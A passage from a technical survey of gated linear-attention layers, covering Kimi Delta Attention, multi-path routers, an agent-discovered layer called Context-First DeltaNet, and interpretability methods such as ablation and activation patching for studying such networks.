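For example, suppose x is always 1 and the labels are 2, 2, 5 and 5 because the task changed halfway. If the gate is 0.1 at the third example and 1 elsewhere, the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 1, and the weighted sum is 10.4. With P = 1/2, the prediction is 5.2. Without the gate, P = 1/4 would give the plain average, 3.5. But P is the same for every prompt, and this layer doesn't divide by the total weight as a full weighted regression would. If all four labels were 5 and the gate stayed at 1, P = 1/2 would therefore give a prediction of 10.

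The proof makes the strong assumptions that each token is a labelled example, that the keys and queries contain only its x part, and that the values contain only its y part. In a language model, tokens of real text aren't labelled examples, and earlier layers and convolutions have already mixed information between them. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist for this computation, not that training a language model finds them. Li and colleagues also analyse which weights are best, but only for prompts made of related regression tasks.

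With a single gate between 0 and 1, a newer pair never gets less weight than an older one, whatever the data. A head therefore can't use decay to discount a digression without discounting everything before it at least as much. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, decay can discount the filler before the needle, but discounting the filler after it also discounts the needle. A text with a relevant passage, a long digression and then a question should therefore be hard for decay alone. If a layer with only one decay gate per head did as well on such texts as on texts without a digression, something other than weighting would have to be responsible.

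### Finer gates in Kimi Linear

Kimi Linear is a language model built on Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which gives each coordinate of the key its own decay. With the notation used so far, the update in *Linear Attention Architectures* is

S_t = S_(t-1) D_t + b_t (v_t - S_(t-1) D_t k_t) k_t^T

where D_t is a diagonal matrix of decay factors. If they are all equal, this is Gated DeltaNet. In terms of the weighting theory, each coordinate now has its own weights for past pairs, so a head can keep some information for a long time and drop the rest quickly. *Super Apriel* (2026) describes some dimensions as storing lasting facts and others as a working memory. The equation allows this division, but training has to produce it.

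*DASC* (2026) used the trained weights of Kimi Linear and the later Kimi K3 to calculate how long each channel (one coordinate of the key) retains information, and found different time spans within the same head. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a related problem in a layer with separate decays but no delta rule. The layer kept track of order but had no memory when every channel started with fast decay, and had memory but no order when every channel started with slow decay. To get both, the researchers had to spread the starting values from about 0.78 to 0.999, which correspond to half-lives of about 3 and 690 tokens.

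Ablations give mixed results on whether finer gates improve a model. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) adds two gates to KDA, one for reading from the state and one for integrating new information into it. The paper compares all four combinations of per-head and per-channel versions of these gates, using models with 340 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens from the same starting gate values. Making both gates per-channel gave the lowest perplexities and the highest average on commonsense tests. The comparison is well matched, but it tests only the two added gates, not the decay gates that distinguish KDA from Gated DeltaNet.

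*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* compares the decay gates in single-layer models with equal state sizes that had to copy sequences. Gated DeltaNet, which has one decay per head, correctly copied 90.6% of the recent items and 85.3% of the older ones. KDA, which has separate decays within each head, copied only 52.3% and 44.9%, even though it could have represented Gated DeltaNet's solution by making those decays equal. Copying requires a memory that hardly decays, and the models with one decay per head learned to keep one. One of them still had 83.7% accuracy when its decay was turned off after training by fixing it at exactly 1. The models with separate decays didn't learn this and relied on their decay, so removing it after training disrupted them.

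KDA may still be better for ordinary text, since a copying task has no irrelevant material to clear and these models have one layer. But training failed to find a better solution that the layer could represent, as happened with Gated DeltaNet on repetitive filler. Training a router could fail in the same way.

### Predictions for multi-path routers

A little algebra shows when a router should beat fixed weights. Suppose two paths produce outputs p_1 and p_2 for a token, the ideal output is y, and the layer gives weight w to the first path and 1 - w to the second. The squared error is then

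|y - w p_1 - (1 - w) p_2|² = E + c (w - w*)²

where w* is the best weight for that token, E is the error that remains at w*, and c = |p_1 - p_2|². If c is the same for all tokens, the best fixed weight is the average of w*, and it adds an error of c times the variance of w*. A router can remove only the part of this variance that it can predict from its input.

For example, if w* is 0.9 for half of the tokens and 0.1 for the other half, the best fixed weight is 0.5, which adds 0.16c. A router that always recognises the type of token removes all of this. A router that is right three times out of four should use weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and removes only a quarter of it. So routing is worthwhile when the paths give different outputs, the best mixture changes from token to token, and the router's input shows which mixture is needed. The benefit should be larger on a mixture of code and prose than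 on uniform text. However, the calculation holds the paths fixed, whereas in training they adapt to the weights they receive.

Qiu and colleagues found a case in which a choice of paths didn't help. They tested SwitchHead, an earlier design that uses gates to combine several value matrices in each head. Perplexity was 5.820 with four matrices, all active, and 5.870 with two selected from eight. With only one matrix, which leaves a gate but nothing to choose between, it was 5.808. SwitchHead's value matrices all do the same kind of computation, while the ASI-ARCH designs combine convolutions with a delta-rule memory, so c should be larger in the ASI-ARCH designs and a choice between paths more useful.

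| Explanation of a router's gain | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It picks a suitable mixture for each token | Learned constants lose much of the gain, and shuffled gates do even worse | Learned constants or shuffled gates match the full design |
| It adds non-linearity | Normalising each path's output, with constant weights, recovers much of the gain | Normalising adds nothing, but gates still help |
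| It lets the layer abstain | Adding a path that always outputs zero improves a softmax router | The zero path gets little weight or doesn't lower the loss |
| It makes training easier | The gain shrinks when each version has its own best learning rate and starting values | The gain is unchanged after separate tuning |

If the first explanation is right, shuffled gates should do worse than constant ones, because their values still vary but no longer match their inputs. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, shuffling perfect gates adds an error of 0.32c, twice that of the best fixed weight.

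Abstention should matter less in linear attention than in softmax attention, because a linear attention memory can return almost zero when the query is orthogonal to everything stored, so it doesn't need a sink. Still, abstention may partly explain FusionGatedFIRNet's low perplexity, since its independent sigmoid gates can close every path at once.

Removing the minimum weights from AdaMultiPathGateNet would be a good test because two explanations predict opposite results. If the minimums keep paths from collapsing, as intended, removing them should raise the loss. But Qiu and colleagues lost half of their gain when they kept the gates above 0.5, which suggests that a layer does better when it can shut a signal out completely. If so, removing the minimums should lower the loss, though perhaps not by much, since they are already small. Both explanations could be right at different times, because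 collapse is a danger early in training and blocking irrelevant signals matters in the finished model. In that case, the best version would start with a minimum weight and reduce it to zero partway through training.

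## Context-First DeltaNet, a discovered design explained as regression

Context-First DeltaNet is simpler than the ASI-ARCH finalists. Each head reads from two memories, a matrix and a vector, and combines the results using learned weights that are the same for every token, so the layer has no router. Its gates come from the human-designed layer it started from. Liu and colleagues published it in October 2026 with exact equations and a reason for the change, so readers can check its explanation more closely than those for the finalists.

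### How the agents searched

The system had 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each began with a different profile of about 2,000 words on the concepts and working habits of one field, such as Bayesian filtering, streaming algorithms or linear attention. The agents kept private notes and could read a shared log of everyone's proposals and results. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose one agent to propose a change. It favoured agents whose recent ideas had improved on the best model so far, but gave some turns to agents with less of a track record.

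Each proposal had to give the equations, the expected benefit and an outcome that would refute the hypothesis. One reviewer checked the mathematics and how much compute the design would need, and another checked whether the idea was new and worth testing. A separate agent then wrote the code. Of the 80 rounds, 63 produced a trained and tested model of about 150 million parameters. The agent that made the proposal then compared the result with its hypothesis and wrote down what it had learned.

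Stating in advance what result would refute a hypothesis is an improvement on ASI-ARCH's motivations, which only had to justify the design. But the agent that made the proposal also interpreted the result, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often the refuting outcome occurred. They do report that 41 of the trained candidates built on an earlier one, and that only nine of these scored higher than their parent. Many of the parents were presumably good designs and hard to beat. Still, each of the 41 came with a reason that had passed two reviews, so such a reason was weak evidence that a change would work.

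The search score averaged a candidate's improvements over the starting layer in next-token prediction, commonsense reasoning and needle-in-a-haystack retrieval. Context-First DeltaNet appeared in round 68 and scored 1.04, the highest of any candidate. The best score was 0.54 in a search without the profiles, 0.56 when agents lost their private notes after each round, and 0.76 when they took turns in a fixed order. Each kind of search was run only once, so these differences could be partly luck.

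### Gated DeltaNet-2, the starting point

In Kimi Delta Attention, the number b_t controls both how much of an old value the layer erases and how much of the new value it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces it with two vectors of gates, b_t for erasing and w_t for writing. Let M_t = S_(t-1) D_t be the state after decay. The update is then

S_t = M_t + (w_t ⊙ v_t - M_t (b_t ⊙ k_t)) k_t^T

In the earlier example, the state returns 3 for a key and the new value is 5. With no decay and all gates at 1, the layer replaces the 3 with the 5, as the plain delta rule does. If the write gates are 0 instead, the correction is -3 and the state returns 0, so the layer can delete an entry without replacing it. A single gate can't do this, because it can only produce a result between 3 and 5. *Linear Attention Architectures* also shows that the update reduces to Kimi Delta Attention when all the erase and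 write gates are equal.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested the gates with ablations. They averaged the entries of one gate vector into a single number per head, which keeps the parameter count the same. Averaging the write gate raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 15.90 to 16.12, and averaging the erase gate raised it to 16.55. They also trained a version without the delta rule that uses the erase gates to filter the query instead. Its perplexity was 16.28, and recall of long identifiers hidden in 2,000 tokens of essays fell from 89.8% to 72.1%.

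The delta rule clearly helped retrieval, but removing it hurt perplexity less than giving it a single erase gate did. Some of the benefit of the erase gates may therefore come from treating coordinates differently, whether the layer uses the gates to erase or to read.

*Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) points out that the layer erases along the key it is about to write, so it can't first remove an outdated entry stored under a different key. That paper and *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) both change the direction in which the layer erases. The GPT-6 Astra agents' best design leaves that direction almost unchanged and adds a second memory instead.

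### The missing intercept

The delta rule was derived by treating the state as a regression, and the same view suggests what a second memory could be for. The state predicts a value by multiplying a matrix by a key, so it always predicts zero for a key of zero. In one dimension, this is like fitting y = ax to data that need y = ax + b, where b is the intercept.

For example, suppose every value is 10 plus a small amount specific to its key. A layer without an intercept has to store the 10 again under each new key and returns 0 for a key at right angles to all the stored ones. A layer with an intercept can store the 10 once and use the matrix for the small differences.

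People came up with the idea of adding an intercept. *Parallax* (Zuo, Pai and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard linear attention leaves it out. The layer proposed in that paper starts from softmax attention, whose weighted average of values is a regression with only an intercept, and adds a linear term.

When Zuo and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter model with Muon, a recent optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), Parallax lowered Wikipedia perplexity from 23.43 to 22.25. With the older AdamW and the same learning-rate schedule, it lowered perplexity only from 25.30 to 25.01. In another experiment, they put a learned gate on the new term. Under AdamW, the gate settled at about 0.26 and the model did no better than ordinary softmax attention.

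These results show that training can leave one of two such terms nearly unused, and that this depends on the optimizer. Liu and colleagues used AdamW. The results are not direct evidence for Context-First DeltaNet, because they come from adding a linear term to a layer that already has an intercept, whereas the agents added an intercept to a layer that already had a linear term.

### The recurrence

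Context-First DeltaNet keeps the matrix S_t and adds a vector m_t, which starts at zero and contributes the same amount to every query. For each token, the two memories jointly predict the gated value y_t = w_t ⊙ v_t, and the layer then corrects them one after the other:

δ_t = y_t - M_t e_t - c β_t m_(t-1)
m_t = m_(t-1) + (c / κ_t) δ_t
r_t = y_t - M_t e_t - c β_t m_t
S_t = M_t + (1 / κ_t) r_t a_t^T

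The first line calculates the error of the joint prediction, and the second corrects the vector. The third calculates the error that remains, and the fourth has the matrix fit it. The number c is the vector's weight, which each head learns, and β_t is the average of the erase gates. The matrix uses the keys

a_t = √(1 - c²) (k_t - μ)
e_t = b_t ⊙ a_t

where μ is a learned point called the origin, with a length below 1/8. The output is proportional to

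√(1 - c²) S_t (q_t - μ) + c m_t

When the query equals μ, the matrix contributes nothing and the output comes only from the vector. The vector acts like the intercept in a regression with shifted inputs, and the μ that a head learns determines which point the intercept describes.

The remaining number, κ_t, keeps the corrections the right size. Liu and colleagues write it as a function of k_t and μ. For keys of length one, it simplifies to |a_t|² + c², the squared length of a_t with c appended as an extra coordinate.

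A little more algebra shows what the vector stores. Its contribution to the output is x_t = c m_t, and substituting the first line into the second gives

x_t = (1 - c² β_t / κ_t) x_(t-1) + (c² / κ_t) (y_t - M_t e_t)

So the vector is a running average of what the matrix fails to predict. Liu and colleagues note that the vector has no decay gate, but new corrections gradually replace old ones anyway. The square of the weight, c², starts at 1/128 and stays below 1/8. At the starting value, with μ = 0 and the erase gates at 1, an old contribution takes 88 tokens to halve. This takes 177 tokens with the gates at 0.5, and only five with the gates at 1 and c² close to 1/8. The vector is therefore an intercept for recent text rather than a permanent summary of everything the model has read.

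### How much the order matters

The layer's name refers to the order of the two corrections. That order determines how much of a new fact the layer returns for all queries, including unrelated ones. Suppose both memories are empty, the target is 10, and each memory corrects half of the error it receives. If the vector goes first, it stores 5 and the matrix stores half of the remaining 5, or 2.5. If the matrix goes first, it stores 5 and the vector stores 2.5. A query that matches the key gets 7.5 either way. An unrelated query gets only what is in the vector, which is 5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

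A step size of 0.5 greatly exaggerates the effect, because the vector's actual weight is much smaller. The next table uses the starting weights, with μ = 0, all erase gates at 1, and a target of 10. It assumes the matrix-first version uses the same equations in the opposite order.

| Order of correction | Stored in vector | Stored in matrix | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector first | 0.078 | 9.844 | 0.078 |
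| Matrix first | 0.0006 | 9.922 | 0.078 |
| Both at once | 0.078 | 9.922 | 0 |

The matrix stores nearly the same amount in every case. But the vector receives 128 times as much when it goes first as when it goes last, because a matrix that goes first leaves almost no error. With the erase gates at 0.5, the matrix leaves about half the error, so the vector receives about twice as much by going first. These amounts are for one token and add up when the errors of successive tokens point in the same direction.

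Correcting both memories at once gives the vector exactly the same correction as correcting it first. Only the matrix's correction changes, growing by less than 1% of the error at the starting weights and by at most about 16% for any weights the layer allows. Going first may therefore matter very little unless training makes c² much larger, although Liu and colleagues emphasise that shared context has priority. They give the starting value of c² but not the values after training. The equations fit equally well with the more modest explanation that the vector helps as long as the matrix leaves it enough to learn from.

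### Four agents and a near-ablation

An agent with the linear attention profile first added the vector to Gated DeltaNet-2, building on Parallax. A second agent let each head learn the origin μ. A third, with a background in adaptive filtering, added the normaliser κ_t. If both memories are corrected at once and the erase gates are at 1, κ_t is exactly the value that removes the whole error, so it may have been designed for simultaneous correction.

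The next revision corrected the matrix before the vector. Perplexity improved, but reasoning and retrieval got worse. A fourth agent, whose profile was about predictive representations, took this as a sign that the wrong memory was absorbing the error first. It reversed the order to create Context-First DeltaNet.

If the last two versions differ only in order, comparing them is an ablation of the order. They would have the same memories, parameters and gates, a much closer match than ASI-ARCH usually had between a design and its parent. The agent also chose the new order before seeing its results, so it made a prediction that could have failed.

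But Liu and colleagues do not publish the matrix-first version's equations or scores, so readers can't check whether anything else changed or how large the differences were. Even a perfect comparison of the two orders would not show that the layer needs the vector. Context-First DeltaNet adds a vector, an origin and a normaliser to Gated DeltaNet-2, whose own gates have better ablations, and no published experiment removes one of these additions while keeping the others.

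The comparison with Gated DeltaNet-2 rules out size as an explanation. Context-First DeltaNet needs 0.01% more computation per token than Gated DeltaNet-2. At the smaller size, its equations add about 8,000 parameters to 155 million, and the vector adds 128 numbers to a matrix of 16,384. By contrast, the extra parameters in ASI-ARCH's finalists might account for much of their gain.

### Results at two sizes

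Liu and colleagues trained every candidate layer with the same amount of computation, so layers that need more computation per token were trained on less text. They then tested the best candidate more thoroughly than they had during the search, and trained it again with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2, 150M | Context-First, 150M | Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3B | Context-First, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
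| Perplexity, Wikipedia | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity, LAMBADA | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Commonsense reasoning, eight tasks (%) | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Needle in a haystack (%) | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Retrieval from real documents (%) | – | – | 32.52 | 33.41 |

On this basis, they conclude that the search found "a genuinely better architecture than the baselines". The best support for this is Context-First DeltaNet's lower perplexity on both texts, by 3% to 4% at the smaller size and about 2% at the larger. However, each perplexity comes from a single training run. All the runs used the same random seed, but that doesn't remove chance from a comparison of different layers.

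At the larger size, Context-First DeltaNet beats Gated DeltaNet-2 on all eight reasoning tasks, by an average of 1.88 points. BoolQ accounts for about 0.8 of that average. Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 56.3% on BoolQ and Context-First DeltaNet scored 62.8%, which is about the score for always answering "yes". Without BoolQ, the average lead falls to 1.2 points, and the lead over Kimi Delta Attention falls from 0.6 points to 0.3. In the retrieval tests on real documents, a five-point gain on FDA accounts for nearly all of the 0.89-point average gain.

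The needle-in-a-haystack average at 1.3 billion parameters combines large gains and large losses. Context-First DeltaNet gained 31.6 points on long identifiers in 4,000 tokens of essays, but lost 15.0 points on numbers in essays of the same length. Without the three long-identifier tests, it scores an average of 4.2 points below Gated DeltaNet-2. At 150 million parameters, it had gained 24.2 points on the 4,000-token test with numbers, so the effect on that test reversed at the larger size. The published explanation, which is based on shared and specific information, doesn't account for this reversal.

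Retrieval scores also vary widely between research groups. On the same 14 test settings, Hatamizadeh and colleagues reported results that average 79.0% for their Gated DeltaNet-2 at this size, compared with 66.9% in the rerun. For the original Gated DeltaNet, the averages are 74.6% and 55.0%. The two groups used different batch sizes and amounts of text, and may also have tested differently. A lead of 0.43 points means almost nothing when scores for the same layer can differ by 12 or 20 points.

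### A test that rewarded the wrong thing

During the search, the system used a retrieval test that took less compute than having the model write out the hidden value. It gave the model the first token of the answer and checked whether the model's top choice for each later token was correct, always supplying the correct tokens before it. With a number hidden in 4,000 tokens of repetitive filler, the small Context-First DeltaNet passed 63 of 64 of these tests (98.44%). When it had to generate the answer itself, it got five out of 500 right (1.00%). Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 25.00% on the search test and 19.20% when generating the answer.

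The model evidently had much of the number in memory, since it could continue the number almost perfectly, but it couldn't produce the whole number unaided. This may be because the vector fills up with whatever the repetitive filler has in common and adds it to every output, which pushes the model towards writing more filler instead of starting the answer. Reading the generated answers would be an easy way to start checking this. The problem nearly disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters, where the layer got 99.6% on the same task with generated answers.

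This matters for the explanation because the search selected designs partly on the lower-compute test. Context-First DeltaNet's retrieval score during the search rose from 28.91% to 50.00%, and about three fifths of this increase came from the tests with repetitive filler. When the small model had to generate answers, it did worse than Gated DeltaNet-2 on those tests at every length beyond 1,000 tokens. The fourth agent also relied on the lower-compute test when it decided that correcting the matrix first had harmed retrieval, so part of the evidence for the new order may reflect the test rather than the order itself. The gains on numbers hidden in essays are better supported, because the small model improved from 45.6% to 81.0% at 2,000 tokens with generated answers.

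### Testing the intercept explanation

Unlike most explanations of AI-designed layers, the regression account is specific enough to test. If the vector helps because it stores what recent values have in common, it should stop helping when they have nothing in common. Researchers could subtract a running average of the earlier values from each new value before it enters the layer, then add that average back to the output. With this change, Gated DeltaNet-2 should gain most of the vector's advantage, and adding the vector should help little. If the vector still helped just as much, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

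Three more versions would help separate the effects of the design's parts: one with the origin and normaliser but no vector, one that corrects both memories at once, and one that corrects the matrix first. If the intercept account is right, the version without the vector will lose most of the gain. If correcting both memories at once works as well as correcting the vector first, the order in the layer's name isn't the cause of the gain. Training these three versions and the full design with three seeds each would take 12 runs at the smaller size, fewer than a fifth of the 63 models the agents trained to find the layer.

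## Examining trained multi-path networks with interpretability methods

Most of the tests proposed so far require training new versions of a layer. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained network, so it can start from a single model. For a multi-path layer, the aim is to find out what each path contributes and whether the router's choices matter.

Searches for PathGateFusionNet and ASI-ARCH turned up no outside interpretability study of the trained networks, and the main results of Xu and colleagues don't include gate values from the trained finalists. In their closest experiment, they change later tokens in a text and confirm that the network's internal vectors for earlier tokens stay the same. This checks for leaks of future information but doesn't show what any path does. The available evidence comes from related models, such as DeltaNet, Mamba, and hybrids that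 combine a recurrent memory with softmax attention.

### Gate values and what they leave out

The simplest method is to run text through the network, record the weight the router gives each path for every token, and average these weights in each layer by token type, such as digits, punctuation or fragments of a name. If the short-range path's weight averages 0.6 on the later fragments of words and 0.2 elsewhere, this would suggest, but not prove, that the path helps assemble words.

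The router computes its gates from the token's vector, which depends on what the token is, so the gates will differ between token types in almost any network. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* describes a related pattern in models that send each token to a few experts. With N experts in each of L layers, there are N^L possible routes, but tokens cluster into a small fraction of them, and the clusters align with linguistic function. One could look for the same clustering in an ASI-ARCH model. Counting only the strongest of four paths in each of 24 layers gives about 280 trillion routes, so clustering would be easy to detect. It would show that the router distinguishes between kinds of token, but the model might still predict just as well with one fixed mixture of paths for all tokens.

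The size of a gate is also a poor guide to how much its path contributes. A gate of 0.8 on an output of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a gate of 0.1 on an output of length 5 contributes 0.5, about six times as much. Halving a gate for every token and doubling the path's final matrix leaves the layer's output unchanged, so training could arrive at either version. It is therefore better to record the product of gate and output. Even these products can mislead, because they may cancel. If y is the sum of all the contributions and y_i is the contribution of path i, the path's share of the output is

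share_i = (y_i · y) / |y|²

The shares add up to one. If two paths contribute 3 and -2 along the same direction, the output is 1 and the shares are 3 and -2. The negative share shows that the second path cancels part of the first, which the lengths alone would not show.

Floors and entropy penalties make the gates harder still to interpret. A floor of 0.05 keeps a gate at 0.05 even if the path is useless. The effect of an entropy penalty is easiest to calculate in a simplified case where each path adds its weight w_i times a fixed cost l_i to the loss. With a penalty of strength λ, training then minimises

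sum of w_i l_i - λ × (entropy of the weights)

and the best weights are proportional to exp(-l_i / λ). If the costs of two paths differ by exactly λ, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Without the penalty, the worse path would get no weight at all. Training can also shrink a useless path's output almost to zero, which makes its open gate harmless. The average gates could then look well balanced in a layer that really has only one working path. PathGateFusionNet has neither a floor nor an entropy penalty in its published description, so its gates should be easier to interpret than those of HierGateNet or AdaMultiPathGateNet.

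### Switching off a path

A more direct test is to turn a path off in the trained model and measure how much worse its predictions become. Some paths can go unused. In 2025, for example, Benfeghoul and colleagues found that some hybrid models converted from transformers mostly bypass their linear attention.

Of the models researchers have tested this way, Falcon-H1 is the closest to the ASI-ARCH designs. Each of its 36 blocks runs a Mamba2 memory and softmax attention side by side and adds their outputs, but has no router to choose between them. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) set one path's output to zero in every block of a Falcon-H1 model with about half a billion parameters. The table includes MMLU, a test of exam questions with four options.

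| Falcon-H1 | Perplexity, Wikipedia | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both paths | 5.6 | 56.8 | 51.2 |
| Attention off | 17.7 | 22.8 | 36.9 |
| Memory off | 295 | 22.4 | 26.5 |

The memory matters far more than the other path when measured by perplexity. The two appear equally important on MMLU because removing either one lowers the score to the level of guessing. As a control, Borobia and colleagues removed an equal number of paths at random. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 20.3%, compared with 19.8% when they removed the memory, so accuracy can't be used to tell which part is missing from a model this badly damaged.

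Random controls can also mislead. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a hybrid with 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and six attention layers. Removing the attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625, while removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average. Borobia and colleagues cautiously suggest that removing attention does less damage than removing arbitrary layers. However, the average comes from five random sets, and removing the one that included the model's first layer gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, which is lower than the 625 from removing attention, so the conclusion depends on a single layer.

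*Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) measures a component's importance by how effective LoRA is when applied there. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while leaving the original parameters unchanged. In the same two hybrids, attention has only 4.4% and 6.4% of the parameters but is the most effective place for LoRA. Attention thus matters more for adapting the model, although the memory matters more for perplexity. Anyone claiming that a router sends tokens to the "important" path would have to specify which kind of importance they mean.

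There are also several ways to turn a path off. Setting its output to zero can produce a total that the later layers never received in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the output with its average over many tokens keeps it at a normal level and removes only what varies from token to token. A third option is to close the path's gate and share out its weight. In the earlier PathGateFusionNet example, sharing out the short-range path's weight of 0.35 would double the long-range path's weight from 0.14 to 0.28 and the memory's from 0.21 to 0.42, which could itself cause damage.

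The opposite error occurs when two paths carry the same information, because removing only one of them may not hurt the model's performance. A 24-layer model with four paths per layer has 96 paths and 4,560 pairs, so testing every pair on short texts is feasible, but larger groups soon become too numerous.

The size of a path's output is a poor guide to how much accuracy the model loses without that path. In Falcon-H1, the amount by which a block changed its input correlated only weakly with the accuracy lost when one of its paths was off (r = 0.27, or 7% of the variance). A measure of how far each path shifted the predicted probabilities did not correlate with the lost accuracy. By that second measure, the memory in block 30 had a very large effect, yet removing the memory from the whole last third of the model lowered MMLU only from 56.8% to 53.8%. But the same removal lowered a mathematics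 score from 40% to 16%, though on only 50 questions, so which paths look dispensable also depends on the benchmark.

### Tracing a fact by activation patching

Activation patching shows where information travels in a network. The researcher changes one token in a text, runs the network on the altered text, and replaces one internal vector with its value from a run on the original text. If this restores the original answer, the vector carries information that the answer depends on.

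Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, applied this to associative recall. Each text listed 32 key-value pairs and ended with one of the keys, and the model had to give that key's value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", for example, the answer is 3. The researchers corrupted the key where it first appeared, which removed the information needed to answer. They then restored the original vector at the input of the second layer, in one of three positions. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for models with 256-dimensional vectors.

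| Probability of correct answer (%) | Original text | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

The attention model uses a two-step method called induction, in which the first layer attaches each key to the value beside it and the second layer looks up the value by its key. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the information has already reached the final key before the second layer begins, so the first layer completes the lookup by itself.

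Patching inside Mamba's first layer showed that the short convolution before its memory moves the key's information to a nearby token. Mamba failed the task without the convolution or with a window of one token, but a window of two was enough. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task, the convolution moved the key's information past the value to the next key. Someone who saw only the accuracy would probably have attributed it entirely to the memory.

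Arora and colleagues then trained models on a harder version of the task, where a key and its value need not be adjacent. Mamba trained without its convolution still scored 93.4%, and patching showed that it had learned two-layer induction instead. Removing the convolution after training would not have revealed this, because the alternative method develops only when the model is trained without the convolution. Allen-Zhu found that the role of Gated DeltaNet's short convolution also depends on the task. Removing it destroyed two artificial skills, knowledge manipulation and hierarchical reasoning, but hardly affected reasoning over facts given in the text. He warns that such differences may vanish in ordinary pretraining at the scale academics can afford.

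Researchers can also patch the recurrent state. Overwriting the entire state transfers everything the layer has stored from the text, so it shows that the memory matters but not which entry does. Replacing the write from a single token is more precise. In a layer like ContentSharpRouter, whose router takes statistics of the path outputs as input, patching a path also changes the gates. Running the test twice, once with the gates held fixed and once with them allowed to change, isolates the effect that passes through the router, which is the difference between the two results.

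### Retrieval in larger language models

Results from small models trained on artificial tasks can be misleading. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, examined language models with up to eight billion parameters and found that transformers and recurrent models both retrieve information in two stages. A gather head collects a segment of text, such as one answer option, into the segment's last token. An aggregate head in a later layer then picks out the relevant summary. An earlier study had found that attention and most recurrent models use different mechanisms. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that study using models with at most three layers on artificial tasks.

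In a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, with later layers removed until MMLU accuracy was about to collapse, disabling a single gather or aggregate head lowered MMLU accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the level of guessing. The complete model was tested on recall from a dictionary of 20 entries. Removing the gather head lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the much smaller losses would be expected if other heads can compensate in a complete model.

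Recurrent models spread aggregation across more heads. The pruned Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while a Mamba2 model needed two heads to keep 95% and an older Mamba model needed four to keep 86%. Removing heads one at a time would therefore understate how much a recurrent model depends on them as a group.

In Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with six Mamba2 layers for every attention layer, Bick and colleagues disabled aggregation in nine attention heads and left the Mamba2 layers unchanged. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 70%. This is good evidence that training can divide work between two kinds of sequence processing without being explicitly set up to. But Zamba2 keeps the two kinds in separate layers, so the result doesn't show that dividing the work requires a router.

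### Reading the contents of the state

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. The researcher might record memory states at the end of many texts, label each with the value stored under some key, and measure the trained probe's accuracy on new texts. A linear probe on a state with 16,384 entries, a typical size for one head, has so many parameters that it can fit random labels if there are fewer examples than entries, so a control probe trained on shuffled labels is essential.

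Even a probe that passes this control shows only that the information is present. A probe would probably have found the hidden numbers in the state of the small Context-First DeltaNet, which rarely wrote them out unaided. The delta rule also lets researchers test the memory without training a probe, by multiplying the state by a stored key and comparing the result with the stored value. This measures what the memory can return for that key, though the network may read the memory with a different query.

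Another approach is to work out how much each earlier token contributes to the output. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) did this for Mamba by rewriting its recurrence as an attention matrix. The general formula, which *Is Mamba Compatible with Trajectory Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) restates, becomes simple for a memory with one decay gate. The weight that token t gives to the value of an earlier token i is

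A_(t,i) = a_(i+1) × a_(i+2) × ... × a_t × (k_i · q_t)

For a delta rule without decay, each later key also erases part of the earlier one:

A_(t,i) = b_i k_i^T (I - b_(i+1) k_(i+1) k_(i+1)^T) ... (I - b_t k_t k_t^T) q_t

In the earlier example, the layer stored 3 and then 5 under keys with a dot product of 0.6. A query equal to the first key gives these values weights of 0.64 and 0.60, so the output is 0.64 × 3 + 0.60 × 5 = 4.92, the same blended answer as before. The weights add up to 1.24, and in other cases they can be negative, so they aren't percentages of attention.

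*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* compared Mamba with a transformer of similar size and found that their attention matrices looked alike, with links between distant words appearing in the deeper layers of both. Bick and colleagues later found that the patterns in recurrent models are smoother, so their heads have trouble picking out a single token, which matters for retrieval. Mamba also has many more matrices to examine, because each channel of a layer has its own, as *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) notes in applying the method to proteins.

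For a multi-path layer, one would compute a matrix for each path and multiply each row by the path's gate for that token. The result shows which earlier tokens contribute through which path. The calculation treats the gates as fixed, so it leaves out any influence a token has on them. It also covers only one layer, and earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens.

### Sparse autoencoders

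A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Researchers try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. To study a router, one could train a single dictionary on the outputs of all the paths and check which features occur in only one path.

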